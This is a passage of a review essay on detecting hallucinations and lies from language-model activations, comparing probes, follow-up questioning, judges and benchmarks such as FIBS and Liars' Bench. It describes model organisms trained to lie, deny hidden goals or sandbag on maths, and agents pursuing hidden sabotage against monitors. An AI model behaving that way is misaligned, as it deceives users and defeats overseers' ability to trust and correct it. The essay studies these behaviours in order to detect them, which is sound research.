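These three groups broadly agree that a model's activations carry information about whether its answer is right or reliable. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* proposes that activations mostly reveal whether the model recalled something. For example, a model learns to associate Barack Obama with Chicago. This association helps it answer a question about his political career, but can also lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". If the activations mainly reflect that the model drew on what it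 had learned about Obama, a probe will have trouble telling the right answer from the wrong one.

The study used 12,293 unfinished sentences of this kind, made from the Wikidata database. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its next-word probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, meaning that the error depended heavily on the subject. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 "unassociated" ones, which depended less on the subject. The researchers then tested how well various signals separated each kind of error from correct answers.

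| Signal, LLaMA-3-8B | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row is the strongest evidence against the older view. Page views require no access to the model, yet they detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. These errors are mostly about obscure people and places, so a probe can score well on ordinary trivia by detecting that the subject is obscure. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about popular subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular ones.

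Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new prompts of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Fine-tuning on associated errors instead raised their refusal rate to only 33%.

The sorting rule partly favours this conclusion because, as the researchers acknowledge, they selected associated errors for using attention in the way correct answers do. Damaging the activations at other points gave the same pattern, which is more independent support. The last-token probe's score of 0.69 is well above chance, and a better probe might score higher, since this one used only the model's final layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues chose the best layer for each token.

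But results from the other side of the dispute support the same conclusion. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognise different kinds of result. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 in identifying questions to which the model gave widely varying answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The claim that "models encode whether they are right" is therefore too broad, because the evidence is good for errors made in uncertainty but weak for errors the model makes consistently.

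A lie detector may even be correct not to flag an associated error, since LLaMA may really represent Chicago as Obama's birthplace. But the experiment cannot rule out that the model represented Honolulu as the birthplace and still wrote Chicago, the more strongly associated city, in which case the probe should have caught the error.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

By 2026 there were dozens of detectors, and their inventors had tested them on different models, prompts and datasets. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 of them under the same conditions on 17 datasets, ranging from trivia to computer code and calls to software tools. They used four main models from the Llama and Qwen families, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the responses. The table gives some of the AUROCs. MIND is a probe trained without human labels, and perplexity measures how low a probability the model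 assigned to its own words.

| Detector | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Qwen3-8B | Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | Tool use, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| CCS | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

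SAPLMA, the oldest supervised probe here, was still among the best detectors. CCS, the only detector in the table clearly influenced by ELK, did badly, though most of these tasks don't come as the yes-no pairs it was designed for. On Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that read internal states averaged 0.659, slightly below the 0.665 average for those that used only output probabilities.

The semantic entropy probe did better on the benchmark than semantic entropy itself, the opposite of what Kossen and colleagues had found. This might be because the benchmark used five sampled answers instead of ten, which makes semantic entropy a cruder measure, or because the probe was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on.

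Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, suspected that some datasets let detectors succeed by comparing wording, because in four of the six they examined, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On HaluEval, one of the most popular datasets, a simple measure of word overlap with the reference answer had an AUROC of 0.98. Their own probe, DRIFT, which reads the changes between four upper layers, scored 0.96 on the same dataset, but 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers to the same questions.

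Near-perfect results of this kind still appeared in 2026. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reported AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 for linear probes on answers supplied by the datasets, including 0.998 on HaluEval. Detectors based on sampling never exceeded 0.54. Aiersilan explains that they could hardly have done well, because the sampled answers have no connection to the supplied answer being judged.

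Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 methods and concluded that only SAPLMA and DRIFT held up consistently. On HaluBench, a dataset they treat as free of the problem, both methods scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across twelve models. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because they also report 0.77 for the word-overlap measure on HaluBench. MIND did well in OpenHalDet but scored between 0.48 and 0.67 in PARALLAX, so the ranking of the other methods is far from settled.

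Hussain and Kantarcioglu report their worst results on RAGTruth, a set of responses that models wrote from supplied documents. They say every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and call the benchmark unsolved, but their own table lists 0.78 for a method that compares activations across ten sampled answers. SAPLMA scored 0.46 in their test but 0.78 in OpenHalDet, with a different model. A likely reason for the low scores is the small amount of data. They used only 500 of RAGTruth's nearly 18,000 responses, and DRIFT had to fit 49,164 weights to the 400 in its training set.

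### Reading a different model's activations

The best evidence that hallucinations in RAGTruth can be detected comes from a detector that does not use the activations of the model that wrote the response. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave the document, the question and the finished response to a second model, the observer, which processed them without generating any text. They averaged the observer's activations over the response at a middle layer, reduced the result to 512 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to 15,090 labelled responses. On 2,700 new responses, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on the observer.

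Without the reduction to 512 numbers, the probe on the largest observer fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.80 on the test. Stronger penalties on large weights worked as well as the reduction, so the essential step was to stop the probe from memorising.

One probe was used for responses from six models, including GPT-4, whose activations outsiders cannot read. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data changed the AUROC by about 0.02 at most. The best observer's overall AUROC of 0.894 is slightly inflated, because the six models hallucinate at very different rates, from 9% of responses for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, and a probe can raise its score by recognising the style of a model that hallucinates often. Calculating the AUROC separately for each model and averaging the results gives 0.857.

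Asking the same observers directly whether a response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues used a single untuned prompt, and a score below 0.5 suggests that it failed with at least one model, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested detectors on a harder task, which was to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. Detectors that read an outside model's activations could match or beat those that read the activations of the model that wrote the text, even when the outside model was smaller. This was a weak baseline, since no detector that read the writing model's own activations found more than 40% of these starting points. Obeso and colleagues had already reported that a probe trained on one model could detect hallucinations in another model's text, and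 took this as a sign that the probe had learned general patterns of hallucination.

These results weaken a common interpretation of every probe described so far, that it detects what the writer knew. An observer has no access to the writer's internal states, so its activations can reflect only the text, any document supplied with it and the observer's own knowledge. A writer's activations reflect such things too, because a language model reads its own words as it generates them. A probe that detects errors from the writer's activations may therefore rely only on information that an observer could also have. To show that it detects what the writer knew, it would have to outperform a probe on an equally capable observer of the same text.

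Few researchers have made that comparison. Kadavath's group made a similar one in 2022 and found that a model predicted its own success only slightly better than another model did. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test a probe on the activations of the models that wrote the responses, and could not have done so for the two closed models. RAGTruth is also an easy case for an observer, because the document contains the evidence needed to judge the response. When a model answers from memory, its activations might contain information about its recall that no reader could get from the text.

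The difference is even clearer with lies. In the earlier quiz example, the model lied by answering "Canberra", but an observer that knows the capital of Australia would find nothing wrong with that answer.

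## Lie detectors of 2025 and 2026, taken apart

A detector would have to respond to the model's dishonesty to catch the lie in "Canberra". Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, tried to build a probe that would do this in early 2025. Other groups have since trained larger detectors and tested them on many kinds of lie. Their results differ widely, partly because they used different tests.

### Apollo's probe for strategic deception

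Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo used much the same design that Zou's group had used in 2023. They ran each factual sentence from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, they trained a logistic regression on the activation at every token except the last five. Leaving out the end makes sense because a sentence cut off at "The atomic number of Hydrogen is" could still turn out true or false.

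The method scores a whole response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. Goldowsky-Dill's group chose a cut-off meant to flag only 1% of ordinary answers to harmless requests. They tested the probe on four sets of responses. One came from role-playing scenarios. Two came from a simulated stock trader that had used inside information. In one of these, the trader reported the trade to a manager, and in the other it answered a direct question about the trade. The last set covered sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

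Apollo's main result was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's released code, which set the cut-off using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. With the correct cut-off, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-playing responses, down from 96%.

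Short answers are one possible reason for such a large drop. Suppose 97 harmless answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring close to 0, and three have two tokens each, all scoring 5. Those six tokens are less than 0.1% of the total, so a cut-off set to flag 1% of tokens is still close to 0. The probe then flags all three short answers, for a false-positive rate of 3%. Reducing that rate to 1% requires a higher cut-off, which misses more lies.

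AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, so the mistake doesn't affect it. Cooney and colleagues trained probes by Apollo's method on newer models and got a median AUROC of 0.91 on lies the models had been instructed to tell. But they also cite a 2025 study in which probes of this type did poorly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, reused Apollo's four test sets to test how well a probe trained on one set works on the others. They trained it on the role-playing responses of a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.87 when the trader answered a direct question, 0.71 on the trader's reports and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these sets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information needed to detect deception, but the role-playing probe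 had learned the wrong direction.

Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation and asked another language model to describe each one. Keeping only the 19 directions that seemed most likely to apply outside role-play raised the AUROC on the trader's reports to 0.88, without using any labels from that test. The AUROC on sandbagging rose only to 0.66.

### Questioning the model after a suspected lie

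Another way to detect a lie is to question the model after a suspected lie and examine its answers. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, September 2023) did this with questions unrelated to the lie. The paper defined a lie as a false statement by a model that has an incentive to make it and demonstrably "knows" the truth. Its detector uses only the model's answers to a fixed list of questions, so it works without access to the model's activations or knowledge of the true answer.

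In the version that Cooney and colleagues tested, there are 50 yes-or-no questions, and each one gives a number

xᵢ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, then xᵢ = log 4, or about 1.39. A logistic regression takes the 50 numbers and predicts whether the earlier statement was a lie. The method works only if having lied changes how the model answers unrelated questions. Lying apparently does change those answers, since the method had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

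Kadavath's group had already asked models directly about their last answers in 2022 with P(True), though to find out whether the answer was correct, not whether it was a lie. Apollo's researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No" themselves, and applied their probe to the activations there. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes the results as nearly perfect on Apollo's own comparison of deceptive and ordinary responses.

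Apollo's probe was not trained on such questions. Cooney and colleagues trained a new probe on them, called Did-You-Lie (DYL). They asked models which country a famous city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when it was not pressured to lie. Then they asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and trained the probe on the activation at the model's yes or no. Honest models and models that deny lying both answer "no", so the probe cannot tell them apart from the answer alone. Two other wordings, which asked whether the model had been honest or truthful, worked slightly less well.

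### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute mainly wanted to know whether detectors work on lies that a model has learned in training. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models trained to show a particular behaviour. But training a model to say that the sky is green doesn't necessarily make it a liar. It may come to represent the sky as green, or it may learn the sentence as a reflex. The team reviewed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

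They therefore trained their own organisms, using two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. One organism treats every user as a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but if the user asks, it denies knowing their gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English. The team trained each of seven such behaviours into both models, leaving out one combination that didn't lie consistently, for a total of 13 organisms.

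To produce the training text, the researchers described the behaviour in an instruction, collected the model's responses and had another model make small edits. They removed any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, then trained the model on the rest without the instruction. They also tested some of the organisms on unfamiliar tasks. The organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. These results are good evidence that the organisms have learned a belief and not just a memorised denial, but they do not prove that the belief is active when the model lies.

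Their fourth detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation, including the tested model's reasoning but not its instructions, and rated its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counted as a detection. For the other three detectors (Apollo's probe, DYL and the unrelated questions), the researchers set the cut-off on ordinary text, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate.

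They emphasise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. They first tested the detectors on trivia questions, instructing 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters to answer honestly or to lie. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The judge's trend may partly reflect which models write out their reasoning, because the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on four older models that don't.

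Results were much worse on the trained organisms. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe and DYL had the same median AUROC on trained lies, although their balanced accuracy differed. Apollo's probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but its cut-off no longer fell between them. Some of the apparent collapse is therefore a calibration problem, which honest answers from the same setting might help fix. An AUROC of 0.75 is still far too low for a confident accusation.

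To test whether training caused the drop, the researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the user's gender secret. Apollo's probe still scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions scored 0.51, so both failed on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. DYL scored 0.85 but did worse on the trained model, which suggests that fine-tuning made the lie harder for it to detect.

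The judge was the best detector on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly because they selected training examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning, which the judge could read. Some bias of this sort is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection. The lies that researchers can verify are therefore probably easier to detect than lies in general.

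Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might help as one tool among several in an investigation, but cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A follow-up question is of little use if an honest model often answers it wrongly, and they found that the rate of such errors varies by model. Llama-3.3-70B, which many earlier studies used, falsely confessed to hidden behaviours in 17.5% to 20% of their questions, while the Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

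DYL also did poorly in a July 2026 contest. EleutherAI reports that a baseline version of DYL had an average AUROC of 0.57 across three model families and two datasets, while a simple judge based on a small language model averaged 0.76. It reports that its own entries reached 0.93 without access to the suspect model's internals and 0.95 with it. EleutherAI's judge first answered the question itself, then compared its answer with the suspect's. This is mostly fact-checking, so it would have accepted the answer "Canberra", but it worked in the contest because most of the lies were false claims that the judge could recognise.

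### FIBS and the same organisms

In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*, partly on the same organisms. They assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a statement that contradicts what the model should believe, and in most of these the contradicting evidence is in the conversation itself. For example, an assistant might receive a file from a software tool and then deny having received it. Labels based on such evidence are valid for any competent model, so the researchers could reuse the same data across models.

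Three quarters of the examples end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The dataset includes every combination of honest and deceptive first answers and replies to the follow-up, so a probe cannot rely on the reply alone, as with DYL's persistent liars.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The simplest averages the scores of separate linear probes. The most complex, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that compares activations across both tokens and layers. To score a response, the researchers append a question, answer it first with "Yes" and then with "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. This cancels whatever the two scores have in common, such as a tendency to score long conversations highly.

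Their main tests involved AI agents working on computer tasks. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden second task, often a harmful one. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer "No". That answer is a lie if the agent has committed sabotage, so a lie detector can be used to look for sabotage.

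The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that monitored the agents' actions. The difference was larger at strict cut-offs. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. However, the researchers set these cut-offs on the test data, whereas a company using a probe would have to choose one in advance. They also hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, which could have done better with it.

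Hollinsworth and colleagues compared true and false denials of a hidden goal on seven of Cooney's model organisms and one of their own. Their axial probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms and 0.63 on the one that gets maths wrong.

Several differences between the tests help to explain why these results look so much better than Cooney's:

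- The FIBS team reports AUROC, so the fair comparison is between a median of 0.91 for the axial probe and 0.75 for DYL, not DYL's balanced accuracy of 0.65.
- They kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, and only honest answers that it passed, which removes doubtful cases. They did hide the reasoning from the probe.
- They used only the newer Qwen model, on which the organisms' beliefs about gender had carried over better.
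- Their training data was more varied. DYL learned from questions about cities and countries, though *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* counts 129,776 responses in its training set, so quantity may matter less than variety.

The FIBS probes' scores may also depend less on reading activations than they appear to. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried a much simpler detector, in which they asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". Its median AUROC on the eight organisms was 0.913, slightly above the axial probe's 0.908. Most of the improvement over DYL might therefore come from the choice of question and the selection of cases. The probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring agents.

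The result for the maths organism is the hardest to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked, so the probe was right not to flag its denial. As evidence, they show that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But such an example also makes the denial contradict something in the conversation, which is the kind of falsehood the probe had learned to detect, so the score should improve under either explanation. Cooney's team had found that the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on nearly all new maths questions. If researchers can always explain a miss by saying the model lacked the belief, no test can show that the detector failed.

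The model organism that FAR.AI built gives clearer evidence that a belief can depend on context. It steers paying business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. For business customers, the probe separated true from false denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When a free user asked about the goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. This is reasonable if the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users. But an investigator who asks in the wrong setting may then learn nothing.

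Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found a similar shift in truth probes when models took on a role. Models told to answer as a European scholar in 1500 endorsed 41% to 89% of the false beliefs of that time, compared with 3% to 6% without the role, and the probes moved towards "true" on these statements. Removing the truth directions reduced the effect by at most 13%, so the models' answers mostly depended on something else.

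Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that nobody had deliberately trained or instructed models to tell. They asked Chinese models 90 politically sensitive questions and found AUROCs of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. These results are encouraging, though they used only answers that a judge from another company had rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful.

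FIBS's creators concede that most of it consists of fairly simple or unrealistic conversations. In November 2026, FAR.AI released *SynthDeception*, a dataset of more realistic, AI-written scenarios in which agents work in several fields. The team uses it to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes.

### Different kinds of lie

Detectors often fail when the kind of lie changes. Kieron Kretschmar, Walter Laurito, Sharan Maiya and Samuel Marks built Liars' Bench in November 2025 to measure this. They sorted lies by the model's reason for lying and by the lie's subject, such as the world, the model itself or the user. Apollo's probe and the unrelated-questions method both performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

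*Beyond Liars' Bench* examined four parts of the benchmark with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its probes were trained mainly on DolusChat, a separate collection of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic probe at two depths in the model. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same test set, using activations from a follow-up question.

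| Lie | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Trained on the same kind of lie, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be something it is not, such as a human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

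An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama gave a similar result in the original benchmark. *Beyond Liars' Bench* suggests that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that the probe had learned to associate caution with honesty, so it scored the lies as honest because they were the cautious answers here. The 0.95 in the last column has a similar weakness, since a probe could reach it partly by distinguishing denials from admissions.

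The labels may also be at fault, because some of the supposed lies may be correct answers. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the dangerous multiple-choice questions, it disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

Training on several kinds of lie did not help much in this study. A mixture of fabrications, exaggerations and omissions was not the best training set for any of the four tests. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a different method in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 answers from eight model families in 12 settings, including flattery, sandbagging and false explanations of a model's own reasoning, and fine-tuned Gemma models to report whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but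 only to 0.70–0.75 on others.

The transfer that did occur depended on surface similarity between the lies. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to read pictures made of text also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, and both involve pretending to be incapable. But detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think some of their "lies" may not be lies. A model that follows a hint to the wrong answer and then gives another reason may have no access to the real cause, in which case it is inventing an explanation without hiding anything. They also found labelling difficult, and about a quarter of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidates.

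The probes in FIBS kept improving as the training set grew to 153,000 conversations, which seems to contradict these findings. But FIBS draws on 28 sources, while *Beyond Liars' Bench* used only 1,000 examples from DolusChat. Hopkins and colleagues had plenty of data, but they fine-tuned the model instead of training a probe on a frozen one. They also found that Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, could identify lies with an AUROC of 0.98 or more when simply asked, so the model's strength may matter as much as the training data.

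### The parts of a detector and their sources

DYL is a good detector to take apart because it combines nearly everything the others use. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compared eight earlier probes, including DYL and Apollo's, and found that they differ mostly in their training data. The table lists the earliest source found for each part of DYL and its test.

| Part | Earliest source found | Original purpose |
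|---|---|---|
| Activations of a frozen network | Adi and colleagues; Alain and Bengio; Shi, Padhi and Knight (all 2016) | Finding out what networks had learned |
| Linear classifier | Köhn; Gupta and colleagues (both 2015) | Finding out what word embeddings contain |
| Labels for a model's right and wrong answers | Mielke and colleagues (2020) | Making a chatbot less overconfident |
| Contrasting instructions to be honest or to lie | Pacchiardi and colleagues (September 2023); on activations, Zou and colleagues (October 2023) | Detecting lies; reading and steering honesty |
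| Question about the previous answer | Kadavath and colleagues (2022) | Measuring whether a model knows when it is right |
| Check that the model knows the truth | Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) | Separating lies from mistakes |

The first three parts are older than the ELK report and are the most general. A researcher could use them to detect almost any property. The other three, which make the method a lie detector, came after the report, so ELK could have influenced them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* credits Alain and Bengio with establishing linear probes and lists CCS as one example of their use.

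The table dates the use of each part with language models, not the idea behind it. Asking a suspect a second question, for example, did not originate in computer science. DYL's contribution was to train the probe on replies to that question, including the denials of persistent liars. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a precedent for this in the probes that Monte MacDiarmid's group at Anthropic built in 2024 to catch models with a hidden harmful behaviour.

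CCS is absent from the table because DYL uses labels and reads only one answer. The FIBS probes are closer to CCS, since they compare activations for "Yes" and "No" after the same question, much as CCS does with its contrast pairs. But Hollinsworth and colleagues train the probes on labelled examples and do not require the two scores to be consistent.

The clearest trace of ELK is in the models that Cooney's team used to test the detectors. The team's gender organisms adapt a design by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, who train models to keep a secret and then try to recover it. An earlier May 2025 paper from Cywiński's group is titled *Towards Eliciting Latent Knowledge from LLMs with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

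## Citations, people and the counterfactual

A shared phrase in a title is weak evidence that ELK shaped Cooney and colleagues' detector. A single paper's reference list may also be unusual, so it helps to compare several.

### Seven reference lists

The table covers seven detector papers from 2024 to 2026, three on hallucination and four on lies or deception. The most recent, *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), studies models that deny knowing things they do know. "Yes" means the paper cites the work in its main text.

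| Paper | ELK report | CCS | Alain and Bengio, or Belinkov | SAPLMA | ITI | Marks and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues, hallucination, 2024 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Orgad and colleagues, hallucination, 2024 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Obeso and colleagues, hallucination, 2025 | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Cooney and colleagues, lies, 2026 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
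| Yoo and Skapars, deception, 2026 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, lies, 2026 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Al Zami and colleagues, lies, 2026 | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

None of the seven papers cites the ELK report. Six cite the general literature on probes, six cite Marks and Tegmark, and four cite CCS. Two of the four papers on lies and deception cite CCS, as do two of the three on hallucination. These citations don't show that research on lying is closer to ELK than research on hallucination, but seven papers are too few to establish a trend.

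Papers on other subjects also cite the usual predecessors. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which uses a model's hidden states to guide its reasoning over several turns, introduces the topic by citing Kadavath's group, SAPLMA, Marks and Tegmark, and ITI.

A citation shows that the authors knew of a work and thought it worth mentioning, not that they needed it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, cites CCS, along with SAPLMA and Marks and Tegmark, only for the claim that models internally separate well-known true statements from false ones. The team could have run the same experiments even if CCS had never existed.

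A missing citation is also hard to interpret, because researchers often stop citing an idea once everyone around them takes it for granted. Cooney and colleagues very probably knew about ELK, since one of the three, Geoffrey Irving, wrote a 2018 paper with Paul Christiano on training AIs to debate each other. Yet the only work in the table that they cite is SAPLMA, which could suggest that they came from hallucination research.

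Six of the seven papers also have an indirect link to the ELK report, because they cite CCS, Marks and Tegmark, or both, and each of those cites the report. This is weak evidence that the report influenced the six, since they cite the probing literature directly.

### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI describes its ELK project as starting from ARC's problem and building on CCS. The project's best-known experiment is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023), which trained models to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and right ones when it contained "Alice".

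Bob's mistakes follow a rule. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so a quirky model should label "23 + 45 = 68" true for Alice and "23 + 45 = 78" true for Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained eight quirky models on each of twelve tasks, 96 in total.

They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates ARC's problem, in which people can label only the easy cases and the model's answers to the hard ones are unreliable. Like Garg, they scored each probe by the share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that it recovered, using AUROCs measured against the true answers. The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, from one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression on contrast pairs did best, recovering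 75% of the gap (an AUROC of about 0.79). CCS recovered 54%. When trained on all the examples regardless of name or difficulty, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15%.

For Alice's questions, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to predict either. The probes mostly learned the truth, which is encouraging for an average-case version of ELK. But the case was easy in one respect, because probes trained directly on the truth could read it almost as well from Bob's prompts (AUROC 0.862) as from Alice's (0.867). ARC was most concerned about models in which no simple probe could find the truth.

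The best probe in this experiment was an ordinary one trained on labelled examples, and Mallen and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio for the technique. ELK supplied the test, in which a probe trained on cases people can check has to work on cases they can't.

They also tried a proposal that Christiano had made in 2022, to look for signs that a model is producing its answer in an unusual way. They collected the outputs of probes at every layer into a list x and measured its distance from the outputs for Alice's easy questions:

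√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average for those questions and Σ describes how the outputs usually vary together. A large distance means the pattern is unusual. The method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour in the training data. It flags unusual patterns but does not identify the right answer.

### Where the people went

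ARC took up this idea of unusual explanations instead of developing truth probes. After 2022 its theorists worked mainly on "heuristic arguments", a proposed formal way to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. In the vault example, such an explanation might show that the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. People could then flag a prediction in which the diamond appears on camera for some other reason. ARC's separate team for testing models' dangerous abilities became an independent organisation, METR, in 2023, and Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. ARC therefore influenced today's detectors mostly through its writing and advice.

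Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, went to OpenAI and led research in 2023 on whether a capable model can learn the right behaviour from a weaker model's flawed labels. Mallen and colleagues describe this work as another attempt to elicit latent knowledge, using fine-tuning instead of probing.

Others moved from truth probes to lie detection. Walter Laurito and Sharan Maiya worked on repairing CCS in 2024. The next year they built Liars' Bench with Kieron Kretschmar and Samuel Marks. Marks had taken the aim of his 2023 research on truth directions from the ELK report. Al Zami and colleagues use Liars' Bench as their main test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* and the paper by Cooney and colleagues both acknowledge discussions with Kretschmar and Laurito. So three of the four papers on lies and deception in the table have ties to this group, although none of them cites the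 ELK report. ELK could plausibly have influenced them through these ties, but nobody has shown that Laurito or Maiya would have worked on something else without ELK.

By this time the same people were studying both hallucinations and lies. Yarin Gal helped invent semantic entropy and also co-wrote *How to Catch an AI Liar*. Neel Nanda supervised Obeso and colleagues' work on a hallucination detector the same year he worked with Cywiński on eliciting latent knowledge.

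### Who paid

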